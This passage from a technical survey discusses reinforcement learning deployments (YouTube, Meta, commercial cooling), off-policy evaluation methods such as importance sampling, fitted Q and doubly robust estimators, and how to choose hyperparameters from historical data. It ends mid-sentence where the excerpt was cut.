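Some operators tune on the real system because a bad setting does limited harm. YouTube, for example, used reinforcement learning to train one of the programs that nominate videos for its recommendations. Rawat recounts live tests of a hyperparameter K, the number of videos that the policy learns to choose as a set. Viewers spent 0.66% less time watching with K = 1 than with the usual value of 16, and 0.35% less with K = 2, while K = 32 made no difference. Another hyperparameter caps how much a single recorded choice can count in training, and raising that cap reduced watching time by 0.52%. These losses are substantial for a company of YouTube's size, but YouTube could limit each test to some of its users and then restore the old setting.

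According to Rawat, an under-trained program that bids for advertising space can lose millions within hours. Meta therefore trained its bidding program on recorded data and used it only to adjust the parameters of a bidding rule the company already trusted.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no simulator and trained their program on live equipment. The program controlled the machines that chill water for air conditioning, first at a university and then in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and flow rates. The team retrained it daily, and 5% of the time it tried an action that looked promising but had an uncertain outcome. For about three months at each site, the program and the existing controller ran on alternate days. The program used 9%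 less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the limits on temperature and other measurements about as often as the existing controller.

Several safeguards limited the harm a bad decision could do. The program discarded any action that it cautiously predicted would break one of the limits. If the program broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old controller took over. Staff could also switch the program off at any time.

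Luo and colleagues did not compare versions of the program on the equipment, because each version would have had to run for three months to cover a range of weather. Testing 20 versions would have taken five years, during which the chillers would have become dirtier and the sensors would have drifted. The team instead checked each new version against a few dozen relationships drawn from engineers' knowledge and past data, such as that running too many chillers wastes energy when little cooling is needed. These checks exposed early versions that predicted energy use well but ignored the effect of their own actions. The old controller had nearly always made the same choices, so its records contained little evidence of what other choices would do.

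This case is a counterexample to the claim that learning on the real system is too costly, at least where a mistake wastes some electricity or makes a room too warm. It also shows that a team can deploy a policy without an extensive search if experts can check it in other ways. But the team could not measure how much each design choice helped, so nobody knows how much better or worse other settings would have been.

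The confirmed deployments in Rawat's survey, which leaves out robotics and games, fit the argument fairly well. They usually involve frequent decisions, quick feedback, mistakes that the operator can limit and reverse, and a narrow role within an existing system. Most come from a few very large technology companies, and the typical gain is one or two percent. Rawat found no confirmed deployment in health care, although Gazi and colleagues cite several recent clinical trials of programs that learn when to send health messages. Rawat's explanation for the gap is that experimenting safely is difficult, decisions often cannot be randomised, and feedback is slow or sparse. These problems would discourage deployment even if tuning were easy, so the pattern supports the premise about costly trials more than the premise about sensitivity.

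### The lack of guarantees

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues gave a different explanation for why operators avoid reinforcement learning where a bad policy could be costly or dangerous. They thought a major reason was that most algorithms come with no high-confidence guarantee that they will work properly. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) makes a similar claim about industrial process control, attributing the rarity of deployment to missing certification. It proposes a check after training that limits how often an operator approves a policy that should have been rejected, with a conventional controller as a fallback. Both explanations call for some caution because the researchers were offering the kind of assurance they said was missing.

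The lack of guarantees seems a more basic problem than sensitivity to tuning. Sensitivity makes bad policies more common, but an operator could tolerate that if they could reliably identify bad policies without running them. Even an algorithm that needed no tuning could produce a bad policy from too little data, so the operator would still need evidence before using it.

### Other obstacles

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, list nine obstacles to practical use, and hyperparameter sensitivity is not among them. An algorithm that needed no tuning would ease only a few:

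| Obstacle | Example | Would easier tuning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Little data from the real system | Robot time is expensive | Yes, trials would use up less of it |
| Delays | A treatment may take months to show its effect | No |
| Very many situations or actions | A website chooses among millions of items | No |
| Limits that the policy must respect | A patient is allergic to a drug | Partly, fewer poor policies would run |
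| Hidden or changing conditions | A website cannot see what a user is thinking | Partly, less retuning after a change |
| Several goals, or a poorly specified reward | Aggressive treatment may have worse side effects | No |
| Decisions needed very quickly | Recommendations must appear within milliseconds | No |
| Training only on historical data | A hospital has records of past treatment | Partly, fewer policies to choose between |
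| Policies that people cannot understand | Doctors need to know what a policy is aiming for | No |

To test how much these obstacles matter, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tuned two leading algorithms on simulated tasks without them, then added each obstacle except the need for explanation. Each made learning harder to some degree, and even mild versions of several combined made both algorithms fail quickly. Good tuning on the original tasks was not enough. However, retuning for the harder tasks might have recovered some of the lost performance, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of the obstacles from the algorithms' sensitivity to tuning.

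Alibaba and YouTube both deployed policies that depended on careful tuning, so sensitivity to tuning alone does not prevent deployment. Removing that sensitivity would not be enough for a hospital, which would still have delayed outcomes, incomplete records and doctors who want to understand the policy. Sensitivity matters most to an operator who cannot risk trials and has no accurate simulator. That operator must use historical data alone to estimate how a policy would perform before anyone has used it.

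## Estimating the performance of an untried policy

The average return in a hospital's records estimates the performance of the doctors' policy. A candidate policy would choose treatments at different rates, so its average return would probably differ. Off-policy evaluation estimates that average from the same records. One approach gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the doctors did. Another uses the records to learn what tends to follow each action, then predicts the results of the candidate's choices. *PERRY* (2025), a paper on confidence intervals for such estimates, also describes "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two approaches.

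These methods differ in bias and variance. *Bias* is the gap between the true performance and the average estimate over many possible sets of records. *Variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one set of records to another. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so a slightly biased estimate can be more accurate than an unbiased one with higher variance.

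### Importance sampling

Suppose doctors give each patient either treatment A or treatment B. They give B to 25% of patients, and the candidate policy would give it to 75%. B succeeds 70% of the time and A 30%. If the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the doctors' policy has a performance of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The candidate's performance is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.60.

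The hospital knows how often each policy chooses B, but not the success rates. It can still estimate the candidate's 0.60 using importance sampling. The candidate would give B three times as often as the doctors did, so this method multiplies the return of every patient on B by 3. It multiplies the return of every patient on A by 1/3.

| Treatment and result | Share of records | Weight | Weighted return |
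|---|---|---|---|
| B, success | 0.175 | 3 | 3 |
| B, failure | 0.075 | 3 | 0 |
| A, success | 0.225 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A, failure | 0.525 | 1/3 | 0 |

The average weighted return is 0.175 × 3 + 0.225 × 1/3 = 0.60, as it should be.

The same reasoning works for longer trajectories. Let π_b be the behaviour policy and π_c the candidate. The candidate's performance is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of each trajectory's probability times its return. We can multiply and divide each term by the trajectory's probability under the behaviour policy:

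$$\rho(\pi_c)=\sum_{\tau}\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)\,R(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_c)}{\Pr(\tau\mid\pi_b)}\,R(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories from the behaviour policy, which are the ones the hospital has. The fraction is the importance weight, w(τ).

Nobody knows the probability of a whole trajectory, because it depends on how the illness progresses. However, as Gazi and colleagues set out, it is a product of terms from the policy and terms from the environment:

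$$\Pr(\tau\mid\pi)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The environment's terms, written p, are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the fraction. Only the action probabilities remain:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat\rho_{\mathrm{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

Each weighted return has an expected value of ρ(π_c), so the estimate is unbiased however few trajectories there are. Thomas proves that the cancellation also works when the policies have access to only part of the true state.

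The proof assumes that the candidate takes only actions that the behaviour policy could take. If doctors never gave B, no record would contain it, and the estimate would omit that part of the candidate's performance. The hospital also needs the behaviour policy's probabilities. A program that chooses advertisements can record its own probabilities, but the hospital has to estimate the doctors' probabilities from their past choices.

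An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the example, the average squared weighted return is 0.175 × 9 + 0.225 × 1/9 = 1.60, so the variance is 1.60 − 0.60² = 1.24. If the hospital ran the candidate policy, the variance of the return would be 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. The estimate from recorded data therefore needs about five times as many patients to be as precise as one from running the policy.

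### The effect of longer trajectories

Now suppose that each patient receives ten such treatments, that each succeeds or fails independently, and that the return is the share that succeed. The two policies' performances are still 0.40 and 0.60, but the weight is now a product of ten ratios. A patient who received B every time has a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. About one recorded patient in a million received that sequence, whereas the candidate would give it to 5.6% of patients. More than half of the recorded patients received B at most twice and have a weight of 1/729 or less.

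For one decision, the mean squared weight is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1/9 = 7/3. For ten independent decisions, it is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of trajectories by the mean squared weight to get the effective amount of data. By that rule, 10,000 recorded patients provide about as much data as two patients treated under the candidate policy.

Most of the records describe treatment that the candidate policy would rarely give. Under the candidate, 78% of patients would receive B at least seven times, but only 0.35% of recorded patients did. In a set of 10,000 records, only about 35 patients would be available for estimating how that 78% would fare.

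With so few relevant records, importance sampling usually gives an estimate that is too low and occasionally one that is much too high. Thomas demonstrated this with a program that moves around a grid for up to 100 steps. He evaluated a fairly good policy using 500,000 trajectories of random movement. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68, although no actual return can exceed 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the true performance to three decimal places, but an operator with a few hundred trajectories could not expect that accuracy.

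In another of his comparisons, the candidate followed one trajectory about half the time, but the behaviour policy had a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ of producing it. That trajectory never appeared in the data, so the estimates stayed far below the candidate's true performance of 0.97.

How quickly the problem grows depends on how much the policies differ. In a given situation s, each decision multiplies the mean squared weight by

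$$\sum_a\frac{\pi_c(a\mid s)^2}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

which is 1 when the policies agree and greater than 1 when they do not. For the Michigan diuretic policy, the factor is 1 wherever the policy leaves the choice to the doctors, and about 3 in the two situations where it overrides their usual practice. A candidate that rarely departs from present practice is therefore much easier to evaluate than one that changes most decisions.

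Rawat calculated the exact variance of the weights for a small simulated problem, and it rose from 2.8 with four decisions to 256 with 16 and 5.8 billion with 64. When he estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated trajectories, he got a lower figure for 64 decisions than for 32, because the trajectories with the largest weights were too rare to appear. An operator who checks the weights in the historical data may therefore see no problem when the estimate is least reliable.

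### Reducing the variance of importance sampling

A treatment given on Friday cannot change what happened on Monday. *Per-decision importance sampling* therefore weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,w^i_{1:t}\,r^i_t,\qquad w_{1:t}=\prod_{j=1}^{t}\frac{\pi_c(a_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_b(a_j\mid s_j)}$$

The rewards here are scaled so that their discounted sum lies between 0 and 1. The method is unbiased under the same assumptions as ordinary importance sampling. In the ten-treatment example, it cuts the variance of a single trajectory's contribution from about 2,352 to about 109. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls from 0.49 to 0.10. In Thomas's grid, the contributions ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6 instead of 0 to 68.

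How much per-decision weights help depends on when the rewards arrive. If the only reward comes at the end, as in the Michigan problem, they give exactly the same estimate as ordinary weights.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\tau_i)}$$

Suppose that, in the one-decision example, 30 of 100 recorded patients happened to receive B instead of the expected 25. Of these 30, 21 recovered, as did 21 of the 70 who received A. The ordinary estimate is (21 × 3 + 21 × 1/3)/100 = 0.70. The weighted estimate divides by the sum of the weights, 113.3, instead of by 100. This gives 70/113.3 = 0.62, which is much closer to the true 0.60. With many records, dividing by this sum lowers the variance per patient from 1.24 to 0.52. The weighted estimate also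 cannot fall outside the range of the recorded returns.

In exchange, the estimate is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, so the estimate is the return the behaviour policy obtained. The bias disappears as the number of trajectories grows, under the same assumptions as before. Thomas showed that one published combination of this method with per-decision weights converges to the wrong answer, and he corrected it by dividing by the sum of the weights separately at each step.

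Neither change helps if the records contain almost no relevant trajectories. Rawat simulated 12 engines over four decisions each, using a coin toss to decide each time whether to keep or replace the engine. The candidate policy, which followed a fixed rule, matched all four coin tosses for only one engine. That engine therefore had a final weight of 16, and the other 11 had a final weight of zero. The ordinary estimate was 2.97, against a true performance of 2.05 (these returns are not scaled to lie between 0 and 1). The weighted estimate was 2.22, the return of the one matching engine. With ten decisions per engine, 21 of 40 simulated datasets had no complete match, so the weighted estimate could not be calculated for them.

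### Learning a value function

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids weights by predicting what would happen under the candidate policy. It learns a function q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in situation s and following the candidate from then on. For trajectories of fixed length, it works backwards:

1. At the last decision, fit a regression that predicts the reward from the situation and the action.
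2. Move back one decision. For each record, add the observed reward to the discounted value that the regression predicts for the next situation. Compute that value by averaging over the actions the candidate might take there.
3. Fit a new regression that predicts this sum, and repeat until the first decision.
4. Average the predicted value of the candidate's first action over the recorded starting situations.

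In symbols, with the function after the last decision set to zero,

$$\hat q_t(s,a)\approx \mathbb E\Big[r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_c(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,\hat q_{t+1}(s_{t+1},a')\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\,a_t=a\Big]$$

Q-learning would use the value of the best next action here instead of the average over the candidate's own choices.

In the one-decision example, fitted Q evaluation estimates the two success rates and combines them using the candidate's probabilities. With many records, its variance per patient is 0.49. Its advantage over importance sampling is much larger with ten treatments. If the regression correctly treats them as independent, the variance per patient is 0.049, compared with 109 for per-decision importance sampling and 0.024 for running the candidate. Fitted Q evaluation can estimate B's effect from every patient who ever received it, whereas importance sampling needs patients whose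 whole sequence of treatments resembles the candidate's.

This gain depends on the recorded situation containing everything about the past that affects the future, an assumption that importance sampling does not make. Suppose B works less well after repeated use and the records do not show how often a patient has had it. The doctors seldom repeated B, so its recorded success rate would be too high for a policy that repeats it often. More records of the same kind would not remove that bias. A regression causes similar errors if it is too simple or if it must estimate the results of actions with few examples.

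*Model-based* evaluation makes much the same assumption. It uses the records to estimate the probability of each next situation and the average reward after each action, then simulates the candidate policy in this model. Lee and colleagues built such a model to train their diuretic policy. Rawat notes that model-based evaluation and fitted Q evaluation give the same estimate when there are few situations and actions and the probabilities come from simple counts. The estimates differ when approximation is needed, because model-based evaluation approximates the next situation, while fitted Q evaluation approximates only its value.

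*Magical Policy Search* (Thomas and Brunskill) finds that model-based estimates tend to vary much less than importance sampling estimates. But if the model cannot represent the real process, or part of the state is hidden, the estimate can converge to a value far from the policy's true performance, even with unlimited data. Evaluating a policy in the same model that trained it adds another risk, because any model error that made an action look good in training will make it look good again in the evaluation.

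*Marginalised importance sampling* also assumes that the recorded situation is sufficient, but still uses weights. It compares how often each policy would reach a given situation at a given step, rather than the probabilities of whole histories, then multiplies by the ratio of the policies' probabilities of choosing that step's action. Its error can grow much more slowly with the number of decisions, but it requires an estimate of how often the candidate would reach each situation.

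In a trial of phone messages that encourage walking, the program could send a suggestion five times a day for 42 days, and did so with probability 0.6 whenever the person was available. For a policy that always sends one, the full weight could reach (1/0.6)²¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁴⁶. According to Rawat, Liao and colleagues (2021) instead estimated how often the candidate policy would reach each situation in the long run. Using data from 37 people, they estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would add about 55 steps in the following half hour, compared with sending none, but the 95% interval included zero.

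### Doubly robust estimates

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with a prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. For one decision it is

$$\hat\rho_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a\pi_c(a\mid s_i)\,\hat q(s_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

If the hospital guesses that both treatments succeed half the time, each patient's contribution is 0.5 + w(r − 0.5). The weights average 1 and the weighted returns average 0.60, so the contributions average 0.5 + 0.60 − 0.5 = 0.60. The wrong guess therefore causes no bias. It lowers the variance from 1.24 to 0.57, because the large weights multiply a difference of at most 0.5 instead of a return of up to 1. With the correct success rates, the variance would be 0.49.

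Wrong weights add no bias if the predictions are right, because the differences r − q then average zero for each treatment. If both the predictions and the weights are wrong, the estimate can be biased.

For longer trajectories, the method applies the same correction at every decision, working back from the last:

$$V_t=\sum_a\pi_c(a\mid s_t)\,\hat q_t(s_t,a)+\frac{\pi_c(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat q_t(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

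The estimate is the average of V₁ over all the trajectories. Setting every prediction to zero turns it into per-decision importance sampling. Good predictions reduce the variance, but the ratios still multiply from one decision to the next, so the variance can still be high for long trajectories. Analysts usually fit q on one part of the data and compute the correction on another, so that they don't correct the predictions with the same random errors that shaped them.

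A weighted version divides by the sums of the weights, which adds a small bias but reduces variance. MAGIC, which Thomas and Brunskill use in their policy search, mixes this weighted estimate with a model-based one. It chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted mean squared error, so it relies more on the model when data are scarce. When they used it to choose policies for showing advertisements, it did well with eight trajectories but badly with two or four. They suspect that two or four trajectories were too few to determine whether the model could be trusted.

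The second protection can also disappear in practice. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark on collecting overdue debts, describes a case in which the method used to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities makes the terms containing the predictions cancel exactly. The doubly robust estimate then equals the importance sampling estimate, however accurate the predictions are.

### A comparison of seven estimators

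Rawat compared these methods on a simulated programme in which a counsellor decides, in each period, whether to make an extra visit to a family. A family can be at any of five levels of need. The true performance is known exactly, so he could measure each method's error over 500 simulated datasets. The table gives the bias, standard deviation and root mean squared error for 2,000 trajectories of 16 decisions, in units of total reward. The last column gives the root mean squared error as a multiple of the true performance, for 500 trajectories of 64 decisions.

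| Estimator | Bias | Standard deviation | Error, 16 decisions | Relative error, 64 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 0.002 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.026 |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.006 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.134 |
| Weighted doubly robust | −0.018 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.209 |
| Doubly robust | −0.018 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 1.242 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.049 | 0.458 | 0.460 | 0.286 |
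| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.003 | 0.601 | 0.601 | 2.055 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.133 | 1.551 | 1.555 | 2.847 |

The model-based estimate was the most accurate at both lengths. With 64 decisions, the typical error of ordinary importance sampling was almost three times the quantity it was estimating. Dividing by the sum of the weights helped more at that length, where it cut the doubly robust method's error by a factor of six.

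The model had an unusual advantage because it used exactly the right five situations. Rawat therefore repeated the comparison with a deliberately wrong model, using 500 trajectories of 16 decisions. The model-based estimate had a bias of 0.38 and an error of 0.41. The doubly robust estimate corrected nearly all of the bias but had an error of 0.78, so the wrong model was still closer to the truth on average. More data would reverse this, because quadrupling the number of trajectories roughly halves the doubly robust method's error but doesn't reduce the model's bias. The two methods' errors would be about equal at 2,000 trajectories.

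Errors in the behaviour policy's probabilities harmed the estimates more. With the wrong probabilities, per-decision importance sampling overestimated performance by 79 on average. The doubly robust method with a correct model had no detectable bias, but its error was still 6.4. An operator who has to estimate the doctors' probabilities should therefore not assume that a doubly robust estimate will be accurate.

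The correction adds much less error when there is only one decision. In another of Rawat's simulations, with 1,000 records, the doubly robust estimate had an error of 0.076 when the model was wrong, compared with 0.093 for the model alone. When the model was right, the errors were 0.065 and 0.056. All of these problems are small and simulated, so the results are more useful for understanding how the methods behave than for predicting which will be most accurate on hospital records.

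### The estimators' own hyperparameters

Importance sampling has no hyperparameters if the operator knows the behaviour policy's probabilities and uses the weights unmodified. When the data come from doctors, the operator has to estimate those probabilities with a model of the doctors' choices. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, trains a program to imitate the doctors and then mixes in a 5% chance of a random action. This prevents an estimated probability near zero from producing an enormous weight, but the 5% is a hyperparameter, and changing it would change the estimate.

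Many analysts also *clip* the weights, reducing any weight above a chosen limit to that limit. In the ten-treatment example, clipping the full weights at 100 would cut the variance from about 2,352 to about 9, but it would also lower the average estimate from 0.60 to 0.29, below the doctors' 0.40. A hospital that clipped at this level would usually conclude that a much better policy was worse than its current practice.

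Fitted Q evaluation requires more choices, including the type of regression, the size of any neural network, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation. Model-based estimates require similar choices for the model, and marginalised importance sampling requires them for the ratios unless there are few enough situations to count. Doubly robust methods need settings for the prediction and for any estimated weights. MAGIC also needs a number of resampled datasets for predicting its error, though Thomas and Brunskill advise using as many as possible.

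Tuning these settings is difficult because no record shows the return the patient would have had under the candidate policy. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why an obvious substitute fails. The substitute is the squared difference, on held-out records, between each prediction and its target, which is the reward plus the predicted value of the next situation.

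Suppose a treatment leads with equal probability to a good state, where the return is always 1, or a bad state, where it is always 0. The correct values are 0.5 before the treatment, 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The value before treatment always differs from the next state's value by 0.5, and the next state's value always equals the return, so the squared errors add up to 0.25. If a poorly tuned regression keeps the 0.5 but gives the good state 0.75 and the bad state 0.25, both errors are 0.25 and their squares add up to only 0.125. The wrong values score better because the measure penalises correct values for the unpredictability of the next state.

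Researchers partly address this by varying the settings and comparing several methods. For each policy, *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) averages three fitted Q models with different random starting points, and keeps them separate from the model that helps choose treatments. It clips the importance ratios in its main analysis and repeats the analysis without clipping. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* reports model-based, fitted Q, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimates for each policy. Agreement among these four is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be, because the doubly robust estimate reuses the fitted Q predictions and all four come from the same records.

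## Choosing hyperparameters from historical data

Off-policy evaluation lets an operator compare policies without running them. The operator usually trains a policy with each combination of hyperparameters on one part of the historical data, scores the policies on the rest, and keeps the one with the highest score.

The resulting policy stays the same after deployment unless someone replaces it. Some programs instead keep learning on the real system, as Luo and colleagues' cooling program did. The operator then has to choose settings that let the program learn well. Wang and colleagues point out that it is harder to estimate how well a program will learn than how well a fixed policy will perform, because the learning program's policy will keep changing.

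### Scoring finished policies

Training usually produces a rough score for each policy as a by-product. Most offline algorithms learn a value function along with the policy, so an analyst can rank the policies by the average return their value functions predict. *From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) similarly used the values predicted during training to choose hyperparameters for a policy that controls buses, trained on GPS records from a route in Chengdu. Buses on a busy route tend to bunch together, and the policy decides how long to hold each one at a stop to restore the gaps.

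Weak regularisation lets a value function overrate rare actions, so this score may favour the settings that an operator should avoid. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Jiang, 2021) reports that the score worked well on some simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong, but failed badly on others, including Seaquest.

Off-policy evaluation estimates each policy's performance separately. In 2020, Paine and colleagues concluded that fitted Q evaluation can be effective for choosing policies. But as Zhang and Jiang recount, Paine's group also named choosing the hyperparameters of fitted Q evaluation itself as an important remaining challenge.

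### The circularity problem

Fitted Q evaluation can rank the policies wrongly if its settings are poor. To tune those settings, the analyst would need to know which estimates are accurate, and checking the estimates with another method that needs tuning raises the same problem.

Comparing predictions with their targets on held-out records does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, where a treatment is equally likely to lead to a good state (return 1) or a bad state (return 0), the wrong values had a lower squared error than the correct ones.

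Zhang and Jiang avoid this by averaging the targets before comparing them with the predictions. They build on an earlier method by Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang. To compare two value functions, the method sorts the records into groups so that each function has a single value within a group. It then averages the targets in each group, which cancels most of the luck in the next state, and measures how far each function's value is from that average. In the treatment example there are three groups:

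| Situation | Correct value | Average target | Wrong value | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Good state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bad state | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The correct values match their targets everywhere, so their error is zero. The wrong values miss by 0.25 in whichever state the patient reaches, which gives a squared error of 0.0625 per patient, so the comparison now favours the correct values.

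With more than two candidates, the method holds a tournament in which it compares every pair. The loss of a candidate Q_i is its worst result against any rival:

$$L(Q_i)=\max_j\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i(s_t,a_t)-\bar y_{ij}(s_t,a_t)\big)^2}$$

Here n is the number of records, and ȳ_ij is the average of Q_i's targets in the record's group when Q_i and Q_j define the groups. The method selects the candidate with the lowest loss. If one candidate is correct and the data cover every situation and action, the method will find an error in any incorrect candidate when it pairs that candidate with the correct one.

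The candidates themselves define the groups, so there is no additional model to tune. The one remaining setting is how coarsely to round the candidates' values, since real value functions rarely give exactly the same value twice. With very fine rounding, each record is alone in its group and the loss becomes the misleading squared error. Very coarse rounding groups together situations whose true values differ. Both extremes usually inflate the loss, so Zhang and Jiang try several degrees of rounding and use the one with the lowest loss.

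The tests covered five Atari games and four simple control tasks, with 50,000 recorded steps used for selection. The method almost always led to better policies than choosing by squared error. On the Atari games, it did nearly as well as fitted Q evaluation with a million steps. The comparison with fitted Q evaluation is rough because nobody knew how to tune that method properly without a simulator.

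The tournament needs at least one good value function among the candidates. On simulated robots with continuous actions, where the policy often improves faster than the value function, none of the methods without hyperparameters consistently beat a random ranking. Zhang and Jiang therefore ran fitted Q evaluation with several settings for every policy and used a tournament to choose among the resulting value functions. This ranked the policies about as well as the best single setting, or better, without requiring anyone to know that setting in advance. However, fitted Q evaluation again used a million recorded steps, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

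In October 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed a tournament that needs no groups. It chooses among estimates of one policy's value function, so it tunes fitted Q evaluation and does not itself choose the policy. For each pair of candidates it computes

$$M_{ij}=\left|\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(Q_i(x_t)-Q_j(x_t)\big)\big(Q_i(x_t)-y_i(x_t)\big)\right|$$

where x_t is a recorded situation and action, and y_i is Q_i's target. A candidate's score is its largest M_ij after subtracting a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the two candidates, and the lowest score wins.

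Randomness in the next state makes Q_i − y_i too high for some records and too low for others, so these errors largely cancel in the average. They would not cancel if each difference were squared first. The multiplier Q_i − Q_j gives more weight to records where the candidates disagree. If Q_j is close to the truth, those are the records where Q_i is most wrong. In the treatment example, M is zero for the correct values and 0.0625 per patient for the wrong values, as with the grouping method.

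Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the selected candidate is nearly as accurate as the best one if a technical condition on the policy and the data holds. A version with importance weights removes this condition but requires estimating the weights. In their experiments, the unweighted version was about as accurate as LSTD-Tournament, a similar method from 2025, and often more accurate on a simulated hopping robot. LSTD-Tournament's guarantee can also weaken when candidates are nearly alike, as they often are when their hyperparameters are similar.

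These tournaments make the circularity much less of a problem, but someone still has to choose the candidate value functions, and if all of them are poor, the winner will be too.

### Repeated splits of the data

With a small dataset, the ranking can depend on which trajectories the analyst happens to hold out. Suppose that only three of 200 recorded trajectories ended well. If the analyst randomly splits the trajectories into two equal halves, all three successes will land in the same half about one time in four. Then either the training half has no successes to learn from, or the held-out half has none to help identify a good policy.

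Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, therefore split the data several times:

1. List the combinations of algorithm and hyperparameters to compare.
2. Put a random half of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
3. Train a policy with every combination on the training set and estimate its performance on the validation set.
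4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits, for example five times in all.
5. Average the estimates for each combination and choose the one with the highest average.
6. Train a final policy with that combination on all the data.

They tested this procedure on simulated tasks, where they could measure the final policy's true return. They compared it with ordinary cross-validation, which divides the data into two or five separate parts and holds out each in turn. The table gives the results for five of their eight datasets. Higher is better, and the last column gives the return of the best policy available.

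| Task | Two-part cross-validation | Five-part cross-validation | Two random splits | Five random splits | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot transport task | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
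| Hopping robot | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,481 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

Five random splits gave the best result on every task in the table. Five-part cross-validation did worst on the sepsis and tutoring tasks, probably because each validation set held only a fifth of the data. Nie and colleagues scored those policies with weighted importance sampling, which needs a reasonable number of trajectories. The two methods that use two splits are almost identical, yet their results differ considerably, so some of the gaps in the table are probably due to chance.

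On the larger sepsis task, Nie and colleagues compared as many as 540 combinations. Selection with a single split was spread almost evenly across them, including many poor ones, whereas selection with five splits picked good combinations much more often. The advantage shrank when they increased the number of patients to 5,000. Zhang and Jiang's combination of a tournament with fitted Q evaluation reached only −1.92 on the 1,000-patient task. Nie and colleagues attribute this to fitted Q evaluation, which suits that task poorly and is hard to train on so few patients.

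Training on all the data improved most policies, especially with only 200 patients, but it leaves no records for testing the final policy. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not accurately estimate that policy's performance. The average from step 5 is a poor substitute because it comes from policies trained on half the data and is the highest of many noisy averages.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

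Suppose that a hospital trains 20 policies and that each would perform at exactly 0.60. It scores them with an unbiased estimator whose standard deviation is 0.05, about what importance sampling achieved in the one-decision example with 500 patients. Some scores will be too high and others too low, and the hospital will pick one that is too high. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the expected highest score depends on the number of policies:

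| Number of policies | True performance of each | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

If the hospital's present policy performs at 0.65, all 20 candidates are worse, but there is a 97% chance that at least one scores above 0.65 and so appears better. Trying more settings makes this mistake more likely. In practice, the hospital would score all the policies on the same patients, so their errors would tend to be correlated and the overestimate would be smaller.

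In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* (2024), Saito and Nomura show that the same thing happens when the policies differ in quality. Let π* be the best candidate and π̂ the one with the highest score. If the estimator is unbiased, then

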